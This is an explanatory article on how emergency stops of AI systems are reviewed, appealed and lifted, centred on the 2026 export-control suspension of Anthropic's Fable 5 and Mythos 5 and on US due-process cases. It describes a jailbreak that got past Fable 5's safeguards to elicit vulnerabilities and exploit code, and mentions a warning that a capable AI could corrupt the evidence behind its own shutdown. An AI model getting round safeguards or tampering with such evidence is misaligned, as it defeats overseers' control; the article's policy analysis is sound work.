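# Review, appeal and restoration after emergency action against an AI system

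## Emergency action and what automatic review means

An emergency action against an artificial intelligence (AI) system immediately halts or restricts the system before the people and firms affected have had a hearing. Both governments and companies take such actions. An emergency order is a legally binding emergency action taken by a public authority. It usually applies to the developer, the company that builds a model or system and makes it available (called the "provider" in EU law). It can also apply to a deployer, an organisation, such as a hospital or bank, that uses the system in its own work or products.

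An emergency measure takes effect before anyone has argued against it, so someone has to examine afterward whether the order was right, correct it if it was not, and settle whether the system comes back or stays off for good. A lawsuit can force this review, but some procedures start without one. Such procedures are common in older fields such as aviation and product safety, but rare in AI law.

### The forms it takes

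*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt running machines, gives examples of nearly every form of emergency action. The simplest is the suspension order. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Aviation regulators can suspend a whole class of machines. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes and let aircraft already in the air fly only as far as their next planned landing.

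Withdrawal from the market stops further supply, whereas a recall reaches copies already in use. Under the EU's AI Act, recall includes disabling a system as well as returning it to its developer. The term is also used for milder measures, such as Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 over its Autosteer feature. The remedy was an over-the-air software update, and all the cars remained in use.

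An authority or a company can also block access through an intermediary, such as a cloud host that cuts the system off or an app store that removes it. An export restriction limits who may use the system. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A company may also stop its own product. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release because it was producing racist output.

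Perez examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and found that something had stopped the system in 241 of them. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, platforms or cloud hosts cut the system off in 34, and technical cut-offs built into the system stopped it in 32. Institutions therefore did most of the stopping. The exact counts are less reliable than this general pattern, because the database holds only reported harms and the two language models that did the first round of coding agreed on the stopping mechanism about 80 percent of the time.

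The hearing comes after the action because a hearing takes time, and the harm may happen before it ends. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established a cause. If the airlines and Boeing had been entitled to a hearing first, the aircraft would have kept flying during it. Legislatures do not always accept this reasoning. Under US occupational-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator act by its own order only where a lawsuit is impracticable.

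An AI developer holds most of the evidence about its own model, and Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system may itself corrupt the evidence on which a stop depends. Waiting for a hearing might therefore not lead to a much better-informed decision. But an authority that acts on limited evidence will be wrong more often, which makes a prompt post-action hearing (one held after the measure takes effect) more important.

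### Two errors, and who bears them

Whoever decides can go wrong in two ways: by stopping a safe system, or by restoring a dangerous one.

A mistaken stop most visibly hurts the developer, which loses revenue and reputation. Its deployers had no part in the dispute, but they may lose a tool their daily work depends on, and their users lose the service that relied on it. These losses can outlast the order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked it, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate by the legal writer Amanda Hale that roughly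 60,000 jobs were lost and deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent. The spill itself presumably caused some of that damage, but a quick win in court did not restore the industry to its earlier position.

A mistaken restoration mostly harms people at risk from the system, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. These people may have no contract with the developer and may not know the system exists. The developer may also be harmed, through liability or a second and worse stop, but its losses come later and are less certain, and in the meantime it earns money from the system.

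A reviewer who acts only when somebody asks will hear mainly from the side that wants the system restored. The developer has good reason to contest an emergency order and usually has the lawyers to do it, while the people the order protects have nothing to contest until the system is back. They also have little say under AI law. Perez notes that under the EU AI Act, a member of the public may complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

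Stopping an AI system can also put people at risk. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through other software with little supervision) may leave payments or database changes half finished if it is stopped. California's S.B. 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

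The balance between the two errors depends partly on the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be for an authority to make an order or keep it in place. With a low standard, the authority will restrict more of the dangerous systems but also more of the safe ones. A low standard is easier to defend on the first day, when the authority has had no time to investigate, than two months later.

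### From the order to the return

Six steps lie between the halt and the end of the matter: order, record, review, appeal, correction and return to service.

The order identifies the system and the ground for stopping it. The record preserves the authority's evidence and reasons, and the state of the system when it stopped. Cutting the power to a running system can destroy the logs that would explain what it did. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require preserving telemetry and the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model.

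Review examines whether the order should stand, and it may include a post-action hearing. An appeal takes the result to another body, often a court. At either stage, the affected party may ask for a stay, which suspends the order while its lawfulness is being examined. A stay restores the system before anyone has settled whether it is safe, so it poses the clearest risk of a mistaken restoration.

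Correction can mean either that the authority corrects a wrong order or that the developer corrects a faulty system. A developer may well want both, repairing a defect to get back into service while maintaining that the defect never justified a halt. The system then returns to service in full, in stages or under conditions.

Perez describes the aviation version as a chain of detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return. The FAA lifted the 737 MAX grounding in November 2020, once it had specified repairs that every aircraft needed before its next flight. In 2013 it had grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, and allowed operators to fly again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Both orders required proof that the danger was gone, but neither set a return date or made the return wait for the end of the accident investigation.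 This is a good model for repairing a machine, but it does not test whether the regulator was right to ground it, so review and appeal have to do that.

### Four things called automatic

People use the word "automatic" for at least four different features of such procedures, and a law can have any of them without the others.

Automatic review, in the proper sense, is review that must begin because the order itself or the passing of time triggers it, without a complaint or lawsuit. Review on petition begins only when an affected party asks. US aviation law has a very fast form of review on petition. Under the federal rule in CustomsMobile's *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*, the recipient of an immediately effective FAA order has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether an emergency really exists, and the Board cannot extend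 the time. This review is not automatic, because a recipient who misses the deadline loses the chance. The EU AI Act has a procedure that falls between the two types. According to the copy of Article 81 in DATUREX's *Union safeguard procedure*, authorities in other member states have three months to object to a national measure against an AI system, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans. An objection brings in the European Commission. The developer does not have to ask for review, but some authority has to disagree with the measure.

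The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company petition for reconsideration within 48 hours of a shutdown order and would allow five days for a determination, with review in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The petition would not stay the order, and Perez observes that the bill sets no time limit on the order itself. If the five days passed without a determination, nothing in these provisions would automatically restore the system.

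An expiry clause ends the order on a fixed date unless the authority renews it. Orders under the Clean Air Act power last at most sixty days. After a runaway oil train killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, the Canadian transport ministry issued an emergency directive on unattended trains that ran until the end of that year. Perez wants short expiry periods for AI orders as well. Expiry puts the burden of acting on the authority, but it doesn't guarantee a review, because officials can let an order lapse without examining it or renew it on much the same documents.

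A system might also return to service without a further decision. The expiry of an emergency order does not guarantee this, because it removes only one legal barrier. Another order may still apply, or the developer may prefer to wait. Many regimes also require a new official act before anything restarts. The FAA, for example, had to rescind its grounding of the 737 MAX. Under the AI Act, a member state must withdraw a national measure that the Commission finds unjustified, according to the text of Article 81 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Some researchers have proposed the reverse arrangement for AI hardware, in which processors keep running only while someone periodically renews their authorisation, so that inaction turns the system off.

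The difference matters because it affects the risk of two errors, stopping a system by mistake and restoring a dangerous one. A compulsory review or a deadline for deciding favours neither outcome, since the reviewer can confirm the order as easily as cancel it. With expiry or automatic return, the stopped system gets its permission back if officials do nothing, which limits the damage from a mistaken stop but raises the chance of restoring a dangerous system.

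### What existing AI rules provide

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments is the broadest available check on whether AI law contains any of this. It covers national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and the safety frameworks of leading companies. The national rules come from the United States, China, Korea and Vietnam, and the regional ones from the EU. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that forbid a particular output, such as deepfakes. He also did not count measures that suspend a single user but leave the system running for everyone else.

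Seven of the forty contain a binding stop requirement, which Perez defines as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to halt.

| Instrument | Who orders or carries out the stop | Ground | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Deployer, developer, national authority or Commission | Risk or breach of the Act | The deployer's use, or the system's or model's presence on the market |
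| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developer, user or service provider, at the request of a central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | Minister of Science and ICT | Breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The company's provision of the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developer, provider or state agency | Serious incident | The running system, or its presence on the market |
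| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Service provider or regulator | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a breach | The content or the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Service provider or regulator | Major security threat, or refusal to correct a breach | The service |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | Developer, by revoking a licence | Licensee disables the label that marks AI-made content | The licensee's use |

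Only the EU Act, the older Korean Act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. Perez argues that the EU Act gives this power to the deployer and its human overseers, not to any public authority. This may be slightly overstated, since his own notes acknowledge that an authority's power of recall includes disabling a system already in use.

He also found that none of the forty gives a complete account of when operation may resume, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Article 81 of the AI Act is a small exception, because it obliges a member state to withdraw an unjustified measure. But it applies only to orders that were wrong from the start, so it doesn't help a developer whose system was rightly stopped and who has since repaired it. Aviation has the most developed rules for that situation.

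The figure of seven in forty depends partly on how Perez counts. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. Counting them as one entry, as Perez's own table presents them, would give seven in twenty-eight. Another nine are technical standards and corporate frameworks, most of which are not legally binding. However, Perez counts some of the seven generously. The Californian provision concerns missing labels, and the newer Korean Act qualifies because an order to end a violation might in practice require a company to stop offering its system. He does not claim to cover every jurisdiction and thinks the list is probably incomplete even by his own criterion. He relied on unofficial translations for China and Vietnam, and several of the instruments were not yet in force.

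A larger limit is that the survey covers only laws written for AI. It omits the export-control power behind the order that led Anthropic to withdraw its models, and the driverless-car rules under which Cruise's permits were suspended. General administrative law may also give a developer an appeal that the AI statute does not mention. The survey is therefore good evidence that lawmakers writing rules for AI have paid little attention to restarting stopped systems, but much weaker evidence of what a developer could do immediately after an emergency order.

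## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

In June 2026 the US government enforced export controls against access to an AI model for the first time, as Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. It lasted eighteen days and ended after talks between Anthropic and the officials who had imposed it. There is no public sign that anyone independent of both sides examined whether the order was right.

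### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It made Fable 5 generally available with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

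It is unclear whether the government had agreed to the release. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme that let officials review a new model for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed explicit government approval for Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected.

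Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to label the company a "supply chain risk", which followed a dispute about military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

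Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies some of its computing power. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter during a call about another subject with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

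Unnamed sources on the two sides, all with a stake in how the story is told, describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 pm Eastern that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

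At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check people's nationality, so by about 10 pm it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

The government never formally ordered Anthropic to cut off American users, but it seems to have wanted that result. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. A later reviewer who looked only at the letter's text would have weighed the case for keeping foreigners out, rather than the case for the complete halt that needed justifying.

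### The legal instrument and its gaps

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on 16 June, so its main features are known, although Perez describes the directive as unpublished.

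The letter relied on two provisions. The first allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals of every country and did not specify the military-intelligence use. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home countries.

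Lawyers disagreed about whether export controls cover a chatbot. Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers, but never receive the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations and has said that potential access alone does not release a technology. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible because some answers might count as controlled technical information. But he adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

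The letter contained almost nothing that would have helped someone contest it. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, said the company had received only verbal evidence. The letter also had no expiry clause. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", which meant until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it, as Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains.

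The letter did not name a reviewer. It instructed Anthropic to apply for licences through the bureau's usual online portal, but a licence application is a request for permission under an order and does not lead to a review of the order itself. Anthropic also could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it is hard to see how it could have sought licences for them.

The letter also did not set conditions for returning the models to service. Officials had demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models, and David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote on X that the matter "should be easily resolved". But Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. These conditions are very different, and Anthropic had no document specifying which one applied.

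On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised the same gaps in twelve questions to Lutnick. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the order, the criteria for lifting it, the timeline and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for identifying an emerging technology. They requested answers by 26 June.

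### The evidence about the jailbreak

The basic content of Amazon's report does not seem to be in dispute. By prompting it, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The argument was over how much this mattered.

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. An official told Axios, without giving results, that the government had run its own tests.

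Anthropic replied that the findings were minor and that other models could match them. In its own tests, several less capable models, including its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders ask every day.

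If cheap and widely available models give the same answers, as these tests indicate, those answers are a weak reason for banning Fable 5 alone. But the results rest on Anthropic's account and cover only what the Amazon researchers extracted, so they do not show what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Officials quoted by Fox Business denied Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, the worry was the strength of the model behind the safeguards, and a small gap in them would matter more for Fable 5 than for a weaker product.

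The government may also have had a reason for the order that the jailbreak tests could not address. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the order stemmed partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. This would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and it fits the military-intelligence provision much better than the jailbreak does. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company weeks earlier, when the government asked it to. If suspected Chinese access was a ground for the order, Anthropic's public defence answered only part of the case against it, which a written statement of reasons would have prevented.

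Anthropic then trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also wrongly blocks more requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and the system passes these to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies them.

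The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That claim is striking because the government had treated the old version as too weak to leave in service. But it comes from the company whose product was tested, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. CAISI's own findings would be the best available evidence on whether the order was a mistake.

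### Negotiation in place of review

Anthropic did not go to court over the order. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and Amodei spent the weekend on the phone trying to get the decision reversed. Herrera and Nolan report that by Tuesday the talks had stalled and the controls were still in place. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, which would include a joint method for judging the severity of future jailbreaks.

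The first result came on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for trusted partners and allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5 stayed under the ban, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the main concern was who could use it.

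On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had withdrawn the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Lutnick based the decision on the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for goods or technology reaching the wrong user. The word "now" suggests that the risk had changed, so lifting the order did not imply that imposing it had been a mistake. Fox Business found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic never withdrew its view that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

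Alongside the new classifier, Anthropic listed four undertakings to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the fixes for independent testing, and show officials its threat reports before publication.
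- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and neither side has presented them as formal conditions of the release. But in the letter that partly restored access to Mythos 5, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic had little power to refuse, because it was negotiating while its two best products were off the market and it was preparing to list its shares.

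The negotiation differed from a review mainly because it extended to future models and did not settle whether the order was a mistake. A reviewer would have asked whether the jailbreak, or the suspected Chinese access, justified the order, and could have upheld, narrowed or cancelled it. The reviewer would have had no obvious reason to give the government an early look at models that did not yet exist.

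Negotiation was quick, though, and it produced a repair as well as a decision. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may serve companies in this position better than a lawsuit, and Anthropic's other dispute supports this. Its challenge to the "supply chain risk" label, from earlier in the year, was still in court when the export controls ended, and HSF Kramer expected a result only in late summer or autumn. A company that is losing customers every day will usually accept worse terms if it can get them in three weeks instead of waiting six months for a favourable judgment.

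Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale would give officials a published test for when to act, which they did not have in June. However, the companies drafting it sell the models it would apply to.

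### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had a serious case for acting as it did on 12 June. Fable 5 was open to the general public, and if officials were right about the jailbreak, anyone who learned the technique during a hearing could have used one of the world's best hacking tools. Publishing detailed reasons could have pointed attackers toward the method, and evidence about Chinese access may have come from intelligence sources that officials could not reveal. Officials also say they tried persuasion first. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking.

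This reasoning is much stronger for the Friday evening than for the weeks that followed. Once the models were offline, a hearing would not have exposed anyone to them. The need to keep a jailbreak from the public also doesn't explain why the government would withhold its reasons from Anthropic, which had already heard about the technique from Amazon and had a strong incentive to keep it quiet. The Commerce Department's spokesman pointed out that the department had addressed its concerns "in just two weeks". That is fast for a federal agency, but no rule would have stopped the department from taking two months.

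### Effects on customers

The suspension affected security teams first. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, and many companies with access were using it to find flaws in their own systems before criminals did. In *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the restriction cut into the already shrinking time defenders had to prepare. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift it. Many of them wanted the models for their own work, but any defence of the order still has to address their objection that a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks also took a tool away from the people who stop them.

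Customers outside the United States had the least information and the least influence. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, and the partial approval of 26 June covered only US institutions. On 30 June, although the licence requirement was gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about extending Mythos 5 to its wider group of domestic and foreign partners. HSF Kramer notes that the company also changed its privacy policy during the suspension to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. Presumably this was so that it could obey another such order without cutting off everyone.

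The return was incomplete for ordinary users too. Fable 5 returned first to Anthropic's platforms, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Within days, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board. Others objected to new usage limits, which were a commercial decision by Anthropic.

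Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so most customers could switch to a weaker one. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh advises companies to plan for the sudden loss of a model and to spread important work across several, but concedes that this may be expensive and inefficient.

### The lawsuit and the hearing

The developer did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a US legal-technology company with staff in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it asked the judge to cancel the order and described the harm to its business as "existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion relied on a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government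 had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the order Legion had challenged was no longer in force.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that the job belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. Ordinary applications for export licences go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said that the bureau does not need their formal sign-off to forbid an export through an "is informed" letter.

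Representative Pramila Jayapal raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models and pointed to the June executive order as the framework for now. When another member asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not come forward.

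## How soon a hearing must follow an emergency order

Anthropic negotiated an end to the June order without a hearing. If it had gone to court to demand one, its main constitutional argument would have come from the Due Process Clauses, which forbid the federal government and the states to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long let governments act first and hold the hearing later in urgent cases. The Court's main rulings on how long that hearing can wait concern food, welfare, horse racing, drunk driving and banking, so they can be applied to software only by analogy.

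### Acting first

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage company because they believed the meat had rotted. A city ordinance allowed them to destroy such food without a hearing. The company refused, and by its own account the officials then shut its whole warehouse, which held about $2 million worth of goods.

In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep for another three months in cold storage. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. It left largely to legislatures the decision of when a danger justifies acting before a hearing, and it doubted that anyone could reliably guard the poultry in the meantime. The owner could sue afterward, and the officials would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit, because their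 own finding would not settle the question.

The company also objected that destroying the poultry would destroy the proof that it was wholesome. This matters less with AI because a halted model still exists and both sides can test it. The justices were much more critical of the closure of the warehouse, which they thought "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company's lawyer chose not to press the point. A developer could cite that remark against an order that stops far more than the danger requires, but Anthropic would have had trouble using it because the Commerce Department's letter formally barred only foreign nationals.

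### The three factors

The modern test comes from a dispute over disability benefits. The government stopped paying a man named Eldridge in 1972, after reviewing his medical file but without an oral hearing. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Court that judges should weigh three factors when deciding how much procedure the government owes and when:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
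- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of extra or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost, even though more than a year could pass between the end of payments and a final decision. A claimant who won would receive all the missed payments, and could often turn to other support in the meantime. Decisions about eligibility also depended mostly on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper, and claimants could see the evidence and answer it in writing before payments stopped. Powell still treated the possible length of a wrongful loss as important. In a 1997 case about a suspended employee's pay, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the three factors and added that judges must consider the length and finality of the loss.

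### From 15 days to 90

In June 1976 a harness-racing horse called Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York, and a urine test found a drug in its system. Under state rules, officials could presume that the trainer, John Barchi, had either drugged the horse or guarded it carelessly. They suspended his licence for 15 days from 10 July. State law entitled him to a hearing but set no date for it, and the suspension stayed in force while he waited for the hearing and then for the racing board's decision, which could take another 30 days.

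In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that officials could suspend Barchi, a horse trainer, before a hearing if they had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds short of full proof. The state's testing expert provided enough evidence for this, even though nobody had yet challenged it. But the suspension was unconstitutional because the law did not assure Barchi of a prompt hearing, so he could have served the whole penalty before the state had to prove anything. The majority saw little or no public interest in delay once he was suspended, and it required a hearing that would "proceed and be concluded without appreciable delay". Four other justices agreed with this result in a separate opinion, which said Barchi had been denied an immediate full hearing and decision.

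In *Mackey v. Montrym*, also decided in 1979, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld by five votes to four a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. A suspended driver could walk into a local registry office and get a hearing the same day. The state said a decision took one or two days, while Donald Montrym, the driver in the case, said it took seven to ten if the facts were in dispute. Montrym never used this hearing. He appealed to a separate board, which offered him a date 29 days after his suspension, and then went to court instead.

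At the same-day hearing, the driver had to disprove one of the grounds for the suspension, whereas in the poultry case the officials had to prove theirs. The four dissenters also objected that the state did not tell drivers the hearing existed. The majority declined to decide whether the state had to tell them, because the lower court had not ruled on that question.

The longest timetable of the three cases applied to a bank president in Iowa. A grand jury indicted him in December 1986 for making false statements to his bank and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him the next month. He asked for a hearing four days after receiving the order, and the agency scheduled it for 19 days after his request, but he sued before it took place. By statute, the FDIC had to hold the hearing within 30 days of a request and decide within another 60.

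In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that even a wait of the full 90 days would usually be lawful. A grand jury had already found probable cause to indict the banker, so his suspension was unlikely to be baseless, and it added little to the damage the indictment had done to his reputation. The justices also thought that a suspended banker benefits from a careful decision as well as a quick one. They rejected his claim that the law had to guarantee him the chance to present oral testimony.

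| Case | Measure | When the hearing took place | When a decision followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *North American Cold Storage* | Destruction of food | In a later lawsuit by the owner | No limit | Lawful |
| *Mathews* | End of disability benefits | On request, after a first reconsideration | Over a year after payments stopped | Lawful |
| *Barry* | 15-day suspension | No date set | Up to 30 days after the hearing | Unlawful |
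| *Mackey* | 90-day suspension | Same day, on request | 1–2 days (state) or 7–10 (driver) | Lawful |
| *Mallen* | Suspension until the criminal case ended or the FDIC lifted it | Within 30 days of a request | Within 60 days of the hearing | Lawful |

These results depend on more than the number of days. The banker could wait much longer than the trainer because his suspension had no early end date, so a decision after 90 days might still restore him to his job. A decision after 30 days would have been useless to the trainer because his suspension would already have ended. The FDIC was also relying on a separate body's finding, while New York relied on its own test and a presumption of fault.

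### A suspended AI model

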